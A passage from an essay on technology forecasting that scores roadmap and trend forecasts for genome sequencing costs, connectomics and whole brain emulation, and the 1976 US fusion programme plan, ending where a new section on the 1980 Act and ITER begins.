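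The roadmap was also more accurate when costs are compared at a single date. For early 2014, NIH's goal was too low by a factor of four or five, while the July 2004 trend line was too high by a factor of more than twenty. The same line was much more accurate for May 2022, when it gives about $1,050 and the recorded cost was $525. This twofold error after almost 18 years is small for a trend forecast, given the typical errors that Farmer and Lafond found.

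The trend gave a good forecast for 2022 because two large deviations had nearly cancelled out. From 2001 to 2022 the cost halved every 14 months on average, almost the same rate as in the first three years. In between, it fell much faster and then much more slowly.

At least one prominent forecaster gave a date close to the one the longer trend implied. Around the time of the first draft genomes in 2001, Francis Collins, then head of NHGRI, predicted that a complete genome would cost less than $1,000 by 2030. GEN does not explain how he chose that date, which was 11 years too late according to NHGRI's own cost series.

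### Why the slope changed in 2007–08

Progress slowed before the steep fall in cost. Between July 2004 and October 2007, the time it took for the cost to halve lengthened from 15 months to 26, as capillary machines neared the cost floor that NIH's specialists had expected. A forecaster who refitted the trend in October 2007, with six years of data, would have put the $100,000 genome ten years away, but it arrived in two. The additional data made the forecast worse because it came from a technology that was about to be replaced.

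The replacement was massively parallel sequencing, a form of sequencing by extension, which NIH had singled out in 2004. The machine holds huge numbers of DNA fragments on a surface and reads them all at once, one base per chemical cycle. Each cycle costs about the same however many fragments are read, so fitting more fragments on the surface lowers the cost per base.

The new machines read far fewer bases at a time than capillary machines. The institute assumes an average of 75 to 150, against 500 to 600 for capillary machines, and some runs produced reads of only 35. NIH had listed short reads as an unsolved problem. Laboratories largely avoided this problem by re-sequencing, because they could align short reads to the reference genome from the Human Genome Project as long as they read each stretch more times.

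The institute's calculation takes this into account. It multiplies the cost of a million bases by 3,000, for the size of the genome, and then by the coverage:

October 2007: $397.09 × 3,000 × 6 = $7.1 million

April 2008: $15.03 × 3,000 × 30 = $1.35 million

The cost of a raw base fell 26-fold in those six months, but the cost of a genome fell only about fivefold because coverage rose from 6 to 30. The timing of the break partly reflects how the cost series was compiled. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand date the arrival of the new machines to 2006–07, but the series used capillary data until October 2007 and switched to data from the new machines in January 2008, which makes a gradual changeover look sudden.

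NIH's specialists correctly identified the limit on how far the old technology could cut costs and the method that would get past it, but they were wrong about the route to $1,000. The Illumina machines that brought the series to that level used the same general approach that NIH had expected to deliver only the hundredfold reduction. Nanopore sequencing, the leading candidate, arrived too late to matter, since Oxford Nanopore Technologies did not sell the first nanopore sequencer until 2015. The ten-year estimate was still roughly right, as one would expect when any of several routes could reach the goal.

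### Carlson's curves

Some people who worked with the trend also expected faster progress. Rob Carlson, a physicist and biotechnology analyst, published plots of DNA sequencing and synthesis (reading and writing DNA) in 2003. Carlson (2022) recalls that the data were hard to find and that journalists and other writers made the plots famous as "Carlson curves".

In *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology*, Carlson (2005) wrote that he had not meant the curves as a quantitative prediction, although they are often treated as a biological Moore's law. He guessed that they were a lower bound on future gains in productivity. He reasoned that the pace of chip improvement depends on planning and paying for factories that cost billions of dollars, while biology is cheap and should change faster.

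That guess has held up well. If we apply it to cost, with the 2001–04 trend line as the bound, the recorded cost was above the line in 2007 but below it from April 2008 until the series ended. The line was almost fifty times the recorded cost in October 2011 and twice the recorded cost in May 2022. Carlson gave no date for the acceleration, though, so his forecast cannot compete with NIH's on timing. He adjusted a trend forecast using an argument about what caused the trend, and the adjustment was in the right direction.

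### Extrapolating the steep years

By October 2011, the cost of sequencing a genome had fallen from $7.1 million to $7,743 in four years, halving about every five months. Extending that trend gives $1,000 around the end of 2012, $100 in spring 2014, and about a hundredth of a cent in May 2022, when the recorded cost was $525.

*The $50 genome in 2014?* (Khan, 2011) quotes the anthropologist John Hawks, who observed that costs were falling tenfold every other year. Hawks expected genomes at fourfold coverage to cost less than $100 before the end of 2014, and thought there was a good chance they would cost less than $50. In the institute's series, fourfold coverage would have cost about $760 in October 2014. The cost first fell below $100 in May 2019, more than four years late.

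Using a longer record improves the forecast but still leaves it inaccurate. A line from September 2001 to October 2011 reaches $1,000 in late 2013 and $100 in mid-2016. Ignoring the jump and keeping the line from 2004 would have given the most accurate forecast for 2022, though nobody in 2011 had a good reason to do that.

From October 2011 to May 2022, the cost of sequencing a genome halved every 2.7 years on average, but the decline was uneven. The cost fell slowly from $5,901 in April 2012 to $4,211 in April 2015. It then dropped to $1,363 in a single quarter, when the institute's centres began using Illumina's HiSeq X Ten machines, and was about the same three years later.

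In *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves*, Carlson (2014) blamed the flattening mainly on a lack of competition. Illumina's machines produced so much of the world's sequence data that the company effectively set prices for the whole industry. Rivals pushed it to improve performance, but it had little reason to pass the savings on to customers. The institute's "cost" includes what its centres paid for machines and chemicals, so a supplier's profit margin raises the figure even if the supplier's production costs are falling.

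Carlson expected no substantial fall in cost until a serious competitor threatened Illumina's market share, although he allowed for Illumina's newly announced machines. Those machines cut the recorded cost by two-thirds in 2015 while Illumina remained dominant. Seven years later its share was still about 80%, according to Axios' *There's a new competition for faster, cheaper DNA sequencing* (2022). A dominant firm can evidently lower prices when it wants to sell a new product. But the cost then stayed flat for three years, as Carlson's argument would predict.

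Costs may also have flattened for a technical reason. Switching to parallel machines was a one-off gain, and later improvements had to come from refining the new design. The cost series does not record Illumina's margins, so it cannot be used to separate the two explanations. Either way, neither forecasting method would easily have predicted the flattening. NIH's analysis covered enzymes, detectors and software but did not account for a supplier's pricing, and extrapolating from the steep years meant assuming that both the technical gains and the price cuts would continue.

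### Prices since 2014

The recent record is hard to interpret because advertised prices differ from full costs. Sources disagree even about what the $1,000 price that Illumina announced in 2014 covered. Illumina said the price included sample preparation, instrument depreciation and labour. *Opinionome*, from the Broad Institute, a large genetics centre in Massachusetts, says it excluded labour and electricity. Genetic Literacy Project's *The $1000 human genome* (2014) adds that the price depended on running the machines at very high volume and did not cover analysing the genome.

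Vendors went on to announce lower figures. When Illumina introduced its NovaSeq system in January 2017, it predicted that the design would enable a $100 genome, as GEN reported. The institute's figure was $1,015 the next month and $525 five years later. In 2020 the sequencing company MGI said its new machine could produce a $100 genome for some users, and it later described a robotic factory that could lower the figure to $15. These prices may be achievable for a customer who keeps the machines full, but they are not comparable with the institute's figure, which includes staff, administration, equipment and overheads.

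NHGRI's cost series ends in May 2022, and the institute has described the sequencing programme behind it as being in its last year of funding, so any full-cost figure for 2026 is an estimate. If the cost has kept halving every 2.7 years, it is about $160 at the end of 2026. If it has continued at the slower pace of May 2019 to May 2022, when it fell from $606 to $525, it is still above $400.

The period used for extrapolation matters just as much for forecasts whose dates have not yet passed. GEN wrote in 2021 that one could easily anticipate a $10 genome by 2030. If the institute's measure kept falling at its average rate for 2001–22, it would reach $10 in early 2029. At the rate since 2011, it would not get there until about the end of 2037.

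### Is the case typical?

People may remember the $1,000 genome because it succeeded, and NHGRI has encouraged them to. In NHGRI (2016), the institute's director describes the effort as the most successful technology development programme in NIH's history. If so, it is a poor guide to how such programmes usually do. The historian Joseph November argues in *More than Moore's Mores* (2018) that the institute publicised comparisons with Moore's law partly to keep the public patient while medical benefits were slow to arrive.

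The objection limits what one can infer about roadmaps in general, but it does not affect the score. NIH published its target costs and dates in 2004, and the cost series would have shown a failure as plainly as a success.

Other forecasts from the same field did less well. *How will gene sequencing transform medicine?* (World Economic Forum, 2015) describes the $10 million Archon Genomics X Prize, a planned race to sequence the genomes of 100 centenarians that never took place. Collins had been too cautious about cost, but he was too optimistic about medicine. He expected that by 2020 doctors would check patients' genetic susceptibility to drugs before prescribing, but GEN found that such testing was still relatively rare. Making sequencing cheap was mainly an engineering problem with a measurable result, while getting doctors to use it also depended on training, insurance and evidence of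 benefit.

The sequencing goal also departed less from past progress than the American plan for cheap solar modules did. A ten-thousandfold fall in ten years requires costs to halve every nine months. Sequencing costs had recently been halving every 15 months, and over the longer term about every two years, so NIH needed them to fall 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast as before. The solar plan needed prices to fall about four times as fast as before. NIH's specialists could also name a method, already working on a small scale, that might provide the acceleration, while JPL's engineers had no comparable replacement for expensive silicon sheet.

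## Connectomics and whole brain emulation

Forecasters of brain mapping have often used the Human Genome Project as a benchmark. Most of the dates they predicted are still in the future, but enough have passed to compare some roadmap forecasts with the trends.

A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers treat a dead animal's brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The images need to be sharp because the thinnest branches of a neuron are about 50 nanometres wide. In a newer method, expansion microscopy, a gel swells the tissue to up to twenty times its original size,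 so that cheaper light microscopes can show similar detail.

Whole brain emulation adds a computer program that calculates how each neuron responds to its inputs and passes signals along the mapped connections. The map shows which neurons connect, but the program also needs values for how strongly each connection acts, how fast each neuron recovers after firing and how both change with learning. Researchers estimate these values largely by recording neurons in living animals.

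Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a model, published in 2024 by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that uses the wiring of all 140,000 or so neurons in a fruit fly's brain. When the group fed simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, the resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. But the group had to silence most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model could not fly, court or learn.

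### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a roadmap to the emulation of a human brain, based on a workshop held in Oxford the year before. They divided the goal into three capabilities, each with its own list of components:

- Scanning requires ways to preserve and handle brain tissue, to image a whole brain at high enough resolution, and to detect the properties that affect how neurons work.
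- Translation turns the images into a model. Software has to correct distortions, trace neurons, identify synapses (the connections between neurons) and cell types, and estimate each neuron's properties.
- Simulation requires memory, processors, fast links between them, and a simulated body and environment.

Sandberg and Bostrom set out a series of milestones without dates. The first are methods, such as a complete inventory of one nervous system and an automated pipeline from tissue sample to running model. The later ones are emulations of a worm, an insect or snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human.

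*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* did estimate when enough computing power would be available. The amount needed depends on how much biological detail an emulation must include, so the roadmap defined eleven levels, from whole brain regions down to quantum interactions. Most workshop participants expected the required level to lie between spiking neurons (level 4) and the chemistry inside cells (level 6). A level 5 model divides the brain's neurons into 10^15 compartments and tracks the electrical state of each. Updating every compartment 10,000 times a second, with 1,000 operations per update, requires 10^22 operations per second.

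Sandberg and Bostrom then extrapolated two trends to estimate when $1 million would buy that much computing. Performance per dollar was rising tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
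| 5. Electrical detail within neurons | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Chemical concentrations | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7. Proteins | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |

The supercomputer dates for a budget of $1 million are all about seven years too early. They start from Roadrunner, which reached 10^15 operations per second in 2008 but cost about $100 million.

The uncertainty about biology is much larger than that. Modelling the electrical detail within neurons, rather than only their spiking, delays the date by 14 years on one trend and 26 on the other.

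Sandberg and Bostrom also sorted the components by who had a reason to pay for them. Commercial demand was already driving computers and virtual environments. Microscopy, image processing and neuron models depended on research budgets and niche uses. A few areas had little support outside emulation, including handling large amounts of tissue, high-volume scanning, inferring function from images, and automatically identifying synapses and cell types. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that these areas were "the hardest to forecast" because few researchers worked on them and the incentives were weak. They nevertheless thought computing power and funding for scanning facilities were the most likely constraints on emulation.

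### How the roadmap has fared

The computing trends held up fairly well. According to a 2026 forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs 67 trillion operations per second. Fifteen of them, at about $30,000 each, cost $450,000 and reach the 10^15 operations per second that Sandberg and Bostrom required for populations of neurons. The forecast that $1 million would be enough in 2023 was therefore right and slightly cautious. The supercomputer trend was a little too fast. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first officially ranked machine to reach 10^18 operations per second in 2022, three years after the forecast date, and cost several times as much as Roadrunner.

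Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) conclude in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that memory and the speed of the links between chips, rather than processing speed, are now the main limits on simulations of mammalian brains. They estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10^14 operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single recent chip is fast enough but holds only 0.288 terabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected memory to be the easier part. For a human brain at the level of spiking neurons, they predicted that memory would be affordable in 2019 and that ordinary computers would provide the processing in 2042.

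The estimated requirement has also fallen. The forum post cites a figure from the 2025 report of 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second for a human brain with electrical detail within neurons, about 700 times less than the 2008 estimate. On the 2008 trends, that brings the date forward by 11 to 18 years. The newer model divides each neuron into five compartments, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom assumed about ten thousand. Nobody yet knows how many compartments an emulation needs, so the date remains uncertain even if the computing trend is exactly right.

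Electron microscopes have improved more slowly than the roadmap suggested. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a microscope with 1,000 beams, each recording a million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second, could be reachable within ten years. That would have meant a billion voxels per second by 2018. According to the forum post, the best multi-beam microscopes in 2026 record 100 to 200 million per second, a tenth to a fifth of the forecast speed.

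The warning about weakly supported areas was half right. Advances in AI rapidly improved the software for identifying synapses and connections. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had fully proofread connectomes of a female fruit fly's brain and a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system. They had also imaged several whole larval zebrafish brains and reconstructed a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, but had proofread only a small fraction of the mouse neurons.

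Working out a brain's function from its structure is an unsolved problem. Electron microscope images show little about the molecules that determine how a synapse behaves, and very few datasets combine a brain's wiring with recordings from the same animal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Researchers have not yet emulated even the worm *C. elegans*, although it has only 302 neurons and its connectome was published in 1986. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. Computer models of the worm now reproduce basic movement, but the forum post reports that they cannot learn and do not represent any individual worm. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons, and Schons explains that a freely crawling worm moves and twists too much for current software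 to follow them all. The roadmap's milestones for the worm, insects and mammals all remain unmet, but it gave no dates for them, so they are unresolved rather than missed.

### Sandberg's combined forecast

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, went further and put a date on human emulation itself. A Monte Carlo model runs the same calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, so that its output is a spread of dates. Sandberg's model generated 100,000 scenarios, each in six steps:

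1. Draw a level of biological detail, centred on the electrical detail within neurons, and convert it into a computing requirement.
2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a random sample of historical data on computing performance per dollar, fit a curve to it, and find the year when the budget buys the required computing.
4. Draw a year within the next thirty when serious work on scanning begins, and add a scanning time centred on ten years.
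5. Add a separate, much more variable time, counted from the same starting year, for neuroscientists to learn how to turn a scan into a working model.
6. Take the latest of the three dates for computing, scanning and neuroscience.

Suppose that in one scenario, research on scanning starts in 2025 and succeeds in 2037, the neuroscience is ready in 2049, and the computing arrives in 2058. Emulation then arrives in 2058, and computing hardware is the bottleneck. Taking the latest date in every scenario accounts for the delay from needing several components at once.

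Among the scenarios in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064. A quarter came before 2053, a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4% before 2040. Hardware was the last component to arrive in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

These results depend heavily on the computing data. Sandberg's main version used a dataset by Koh and Magee, and he repeated it with an older dataset by William Nordhaus. He fitted an S-shaped curve to both, reasoning that physical limits must eventually stop the growth. He also tried an exponential, which follows the long-run trend and so gives less weight to the faster progress after 2000.

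| Computing trend | Middle half of dates | Median | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last | Never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee, S-curve | 2053–2080 | 2064 | 56% | 8% | 35% | 20% |
| Nordhaus, S-curve | 2047–2074 | 2059 | 32% | 17% | 51% | 51% |
| Plain exponential | 2101–2129 | 2115 | most | few | few | none |

The medians should be read alongside the last column, because they leave out scenarios in which computing levels off before it is good enough for emulation. If those scenarios are included, the main version reaches even odds around 2070 instead of 2064. The Nordhaus version, despite a median five years earlier, never reaches even odds because emulation never arrives in 51% of its scenarios.

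Sandberg used trend extrapolation only for the hardware date. He had no measured rate of progress for scanning or neuroscience. He based the ten years for scanning on projects such as the sequencing of the human genome, and doubted that anyone could estimate the time needed to interpret the scans. He described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses. Even the hardware trend is very uncertain at long range, with a 90% interval for computing performance per dollar in 2100 that spans 37 orders of magnitude.

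The forecast will remain unresolved for decades, but one of its assumptions already looks doubtful. Sandberg left out memory because he expected it to become sufficient many years before processing power did. If memory is the tighter limit, as Zanichelli and colleagues found, the hardware dates are too early for any given level of detail.

### Recording living neurons

Forecasts about recording tools had shorter deadlines, so we can score more of them. In 2013, a group from Google, Brown and Stanford sorted tools for studying the brain into those likely to deliver within one to two, two to five, and five to ten years (Dean, Ahanonu and colleagues, *On the Technology Prospects and Investment Opportunities for Scalable Neuroscience*).

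They expected incremental improvements in established methods such as magnetic resonance imaging during the first two years, a prediction too vague to be proved wrong.

For 2015 to 2018, they looked to tools adapted from biology. They thought proof-of-concept demonstrations were likely within a few years, such as labelling cells with DNA barcodes and using sequencing machines to map every connection in a piece of tissue. Barcoding did become important, but the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe labels neurons with combinations of proteins, which researchers read with a microscope. Nearly all connectomes detailed enough to show synapses are still made with electron microscopy.

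Dean and colleagues' most precise prediction was that in about five years manufacturers would be able to make a chip the size of a cell, less than 10 micrometres across, with about 10,000 transistors. Such a chip could sit beside a neuron and record it. In 2018 Apple's A12 phone processor had 6.9 billion transistors on about 83 square millimetres, or roughly 8,300 in a 10-micrometre square. The part of the forecast that came from Moore's law was therefore close.

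The recording device itself was not developed. It also needed a tiny power supply, materials that would not poison cells and a way to send data out of the brain. The forecasters had warned that sending data out would probably require fundamental advances, but they still expected nanoscale sensors and robotic devices to "revolutionize health care" within five to ten years. That had not happened by 2023. Schons names only implanted electrodes and light microscopy as able to record individual neurons well enough to train accurate models, and both methods existed in 2013.

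Electrode recording and optical imaging have both improved faster than their past trend. Stevenson and Kording (2011) found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Zanichelli and colleagues put electrode recordings at a few hundred neurons in 2008. Doubling every seven years would have brought that to one or two thousand by 2025, but the best probes recorded several thousand. Optical imaging improved much more, from a few thousand neurons to about a million in the mouse cortex.

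Part of the optical gain comes from giving up speed, because the usual imaging method is too slow to catch every signal a neuron sends. Zanichelli and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the number of neurons by the sampling rate, and find about a hundredfold improvement since 2008, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Schons's figures give a similar rate over a longer period. He compares five cells sampled 200 times a second in the 1980s with a million cells sampled 20 times a second today. The increase is 20,000-fold in forty years, or a doubling every 2.8 years, although Schons himself rounds it to a thousandfold.

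Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements per second, about 700 times the present rate. If the recent trend continued, recordings would reach that rate around 2050. But a component analysis gives good reasons to doubt that it will continue, because electrodes damage the tissue they pass through and light microscopes cannot see deep into a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammalian brains neuron by neuron to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Neither limit applies to mapping a connectome, which is done after the animal has died.

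### The price of a mouse connectome

Mapping a whole mouse brain is the next large goal for connectomics, and researchers have estimated the cost component by component several times. In 2013, one group calculated that imaging the brain with electron microscopes could cost less than $100 million. They said tracing would be the main expense but gave no firm price for it, because better algorithms might cut the cost dramatically.

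The same group proposed much cheaper routes. Light microscopes might read molecular labels at each synapse, identifying the two connected cells without tracing, for under $10 million. Sequencing machines might read pairs of DNA barcodes exchanged between connected cells, for $100,000 to $1 million. If sequencing costs fell further, a map of the mouse cortex alone might cost $1,000. These estimates assumed the methods would work and gave no dates. No one has yet made a mouse connectome by any route.

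Ten years later, the research charity Wellcome commissioned a fuller plan. *Scaling up connectomics* recommended aiming for a whole mouse connectome within 10 to 15 years, or between 2033 and 2038. According to Schons, the report estimated that running twenty electron microscopes for about five years would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

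The cost is that high because the work takes so much human labour. According to the forum post, experts working on a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that pace, 70 million mouse neurons would take 245 million hours, or about 120,000 working years. Wellcome estimated about 100,000.

*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer. Payne says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total, though the figures he quotes imply 86% to 95%. Either way, the 2013 analysis and the Wellcome report both correctly identified proofreading as the bottleneck.

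The proofreading bottleneck has since eased. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, an AI system for tracing neurons that, according to Schons, allows proofreading of 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If those are hours of human work, proofreading a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take some 3,700 working years, 27 times less than Wellcome estimated. Dividing the proofreading cost by the same factor gives $260 million to $780 million, which is close to the cost of imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues also judge that, for cubic-millimetre volumes, the new tools bring the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging. They still call proofreading an important bottleneck, particularly for mammals, whose neurons are large and have complicated shapes.

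Wellcome estimated the cost of proofreading "with today's technology" and urged funders to reduce it, so the estimate was not a prediction that the cost would stay high. But anyone who used it to forecast when the mouse connectome would be finished would have relied on a cost that fell more than tenfold within about two years. The 2013 group showed better judgment by declining to forecast the cost of tracing.

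Later component estimates are much lower. Payne, who leads work on protein barcodes at the non-profit research organisation E11 Bio, predicted in December 2024 that a mouse connectome could be possible in five years at a hundredth of the previous cost. Schons also sees a path to one in about five years, for $100 million. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne suggest the cost could fall to nearer $30 million. Payne has a stake in these figures, since E11 Bio is developing the method and looking for funders.

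A hundredfold fall in cost over five years means halving the cost every nine months, the same pace NIH set for the $1,000 genome. Connectomics costs have been falling much more slowly than sequencing costs were when NIH set that target.

### The trend in cost per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, including preparation, imaging and proofreading. Recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. The cost per neuron therefore fell 165-fold from 1986 to 2025, which is 7.4 halvings in 39 years, or one every 5.3 years.

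At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. A $1 billion map requires the cost to fall to about $14 per neuron. That would take 2.8 more halvings, which the trend reaches in about 2040. A $100 million map would take another 3.3 halvings, which the trend reaches around 2057.

| Forecast for a mouse connectome | Basis | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Components, with barcoding | End of 2029 | Unresolved |
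| Schons, for $100 million | Components, with recent advances | About five years after funding | Unresolved, conditional on money |
| Wellcome | Target informed by components | 2033–2038 | Unresolved |
| Cost per neuron, for $1 billion | Trend | About 2040 | Unresolved |
| Cost per neuron, for $100 million | Trend | About 2057 | Unresolved |

The component forecasts therefore put a map costing around $100 million more than 25 years earlier than the trend does. The trend deserves less weight here than the cost series for solar modules or genomes, because it does not follow the price of one product. It is based on only a handful of estimates over nearly four decades, first for a worm, then a fruit fly, then a fish, and the forecast extends it to a fourth animal.

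Cost per neuron also depends on the animal. Payne estimates that a mouse brain is about 6,500 times the size of a fly's, while Schons estimates that it has about 500 times as many neurons. There is therefore about 13 times as much tissue to slice and image per neuron in a mouse. If cost depends more on tissue volume than on the number of neurons, moving from a fly to a mouse could raise the cost per neuron thirteenfold, undoing almost twenty years of progress at the trend rate.

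Other differences could make the trend too pessimistic. The worm project spread its costs over 302 neurons, while a mouse project could spread the cost of its microscopes and software over 70 million. Some of the fall since 1986 probably comes from this larger scale rather than better technology, and a mouse project would gain from a further increase in scale. Fruit fly neurons are also finer than mouse neurons, so mapping them takes sharper images.

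Preparing the tissue is also difficult. The Simons Foundation (2021) warns that "mice are not bigger flies", because researchers must develop new ways to stain, cut and scan a mammal's brain. Current projects aim at volumes of 10 cubic millimetres, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate to be 2% to 3% of a mouse brain. From the costs of these projects, forecasters would have a second price for mouse tissue and could begin to estimate a trend within one species.

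## Fusion energy

In 1976, US fusion planners gave a separate forecast date for each level of funding, because their forecast depended on money that nobody had yet promised. People still disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or nobody ever tried the plan. Forecasts for the mouse connectome also depend on money that nobody has yet promised.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei fuse to form a helium nucleus, which carries about a fifth of the energy, and a neutron, which carries the rest. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse in useful numbers only at around 100 million degrees or more. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from the nuclei. A tokamak holds the plasma inside a doughnut-shaped magnetic field.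 In laser fusion, a burst of laser energy crushes a tiny capsule of fuel, which burns before it can fly apart.

The plasma must be dense, hot and slow to lose its heat. Researchers combine these requirements in the triple product:

triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

The triple product is a plasma's density times its temperature times its confinement time, which is roughly how long the plasma would stay hot if the heating stopped. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, compiled triple products for experiments going back to the 1950s. They warn that the triple product alone does not determine how much energy an experiment releases, because higher density can make up for a short confinement time but nothing can make up for a low temperature.

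Scientific gain is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the fuel. A gain of 1 is scientific breakeven, but a power plant needs far more. A tokamak with 50 megawatts of heating and a gain of 10 produces 500 megawatts of fusion power, so 550 megawatts of heat leave the plasma. If the plant converts 40% of that heat into electricity, it generates 220 megawatts. If its heating systems are also 40% efficient, they use 125 megawatts, which leaves 95 for the magnets, pumps, refrigeration and customers. With a gain of 5, the same plant would generate less electricity than its heating systems use. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical fusion needs a gain of at least about 20 for magnetic confinement, or 100 for laser fusion.

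A power plant also has to make its own tritium, which is very scarce in nature, and survive years of neutron bombardment. Neither the triple product nor scientific gain measures progress on those problems.

### The 1976 plan

In 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration, the agency then in charge of U.S. fusion research, published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. Stephen Dean chaired the agency's planning committee. The plan aimed at a demonstration reactor that would produce electricity reliably and cheaply enough for industry to build commercial versions.

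The planners worked forwards from the existing programme and backwards from the demonstration reactor. They listed 21 elements that the reactor would need. Four concerned physics, such as keeping impurities out of the plasma, and seventeen concerned engineering, including superconducting magnets, tritium processing, materials and maintenance. The main route ran through a series of tokamaks:

- The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton would burn deuterium and tritium. It would start operating in mid-1981.
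- An ignition test reactor, or a prototype of a power reactor, would follow in 1985.
- An engineering test reactor would try out materials and components from 1988.
- An experimental power reactor would produce net electricity from 1991.
- The demonstration reactor would operate in 1998.

These dates are for the third of five funding paths, the planners' reference case. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until the demonstration reactor starts up.

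| Funding path | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level-of-effort research | Possibly never | Not given |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Path II costs more than path IV because it includes twelve more years of spending on laboratories and staff. The planners wrote that on path I a practical fusion power system "might never be built".

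The dates also depended on technical results. On path III, good results would bring the demonstration reactor forward to 1995, while disappointing ones would delay it until 2005, adding only seven years to a 22-year programme. Poor results would lead to a reassessment, with no date.

The schedule had almost no slack and left each machine hardly any time to influence the design of the next. The planners would choose the design of the 1985 machine in 1979, two years before TFTR was due to run. Work on the experimental power reactor would begin in 1985, when that machine started up, and work on the demonstration reactor in 1991, when the experimental reactor started up. Given the planning fallacy that Kahneman and Tversky described, delays would be likely in such a plan even with generous funding.

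### Was the forecast ever tested?

Funding fell short of both paths. The US magnetic fusion budget peaked in 1984 at about $470 million, worth roughly $300 million in 1978 dollars, while path II assumed $413 million for that year and path III assumed $648 million. By 1990, inflation and cuts had reduced the budget to less than $200 million in 1978 dollars, while path III called for $746 million. From 1978 to 1998 the programme received roughly a third of the path III total.

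The dates on paths II to V, including 1998, were conditional on funding and so remain untested. The United States followed something close to path I, and the planners' forecast for that path has been right so far. But the forecast was only "might never", which would have been hard to prove wrong.

The plan's early machines give some evidence about what full funding would have achieved. Congress did fund TFTR, which produced its first plasma in December 1982, about a year and a half late. Its designers had aimed for scientific breakeven, but its best gain was a little under 0.3. It first used a half-and-half mixture of deuterium and tritium in 1993. Tight budgets explain part of that eleven-year wait, but not the low gain.

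The planners knew they were extrapolating into unfamiliar physics. Theory predicted that heat would escape differently once electrons passed 10 to 20 million degrees, and the first machine able to test this had begun operating only in December 1975. In the early 1980s, researchers found that plasmas held their heat less well as heating power increased. In 1982 a German tokamak unexpectedly entered a state that roughly doubled the confinement time, recovering much of the loss.

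The plan also proposed a large magnetic mirror, a straight device that reflects plasma back from its ends. The government spent $372 million on the Mirror Fusion Test Facility in California, then mothballed it in 1986, the day after construction ended. Budget cuts were the immediate cause, but mirrors had also become less attractive as power plants because they repeatedly needed more complicated magnets to stop plasma leaking out.

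The cost estimates were probably much too low as well. The plan allowed $800 million to build the experimental power reactor, or $3 billion to $4 billion in today's money. ITER, a comparable international tokamak under construction in southern France, has an estimated cost of more than €20 billion and will produce no electricity. Dividing the manufacturing among many countries has made ITER more expensive, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The planners predicted size more accurately. They expected a reactor plasma to have a radius of two to four metres and carry about 10 million amperes. ITER's will have a radius of two metres and carry 15 million.

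Many of the engineering elements remained undeveloped. After the United States, Europe and Japan had all built large tokamaks, Stephen Dean and colleagues still wrote that a reactor's nuclear technology "must be developed substantially". No fusion machine has yet bred the tritium it burns, and no test facility has exposed materials to the neutron dose they would receive over a reactor's lifetime.

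In 1976 the US programme employed about a third of the people working on fusion worldwide. If that share held and other countries had similar costs per person, the world spent roughly as much on fusion between 1978 and 1998 as path III required. That spending did not produce a demonstration reactor, although it was split among national programmes that partly duplicated one another.

Both readings are needed. The funding failure left the 1998 date untested and delayed work that might have solved the engineering problems. But TFTR's low gain, the lack of slack and the underestimated costs make it likely that a fully funded programme would have been late too, though nobody can say by how much.

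### The 1980 Act and ITER

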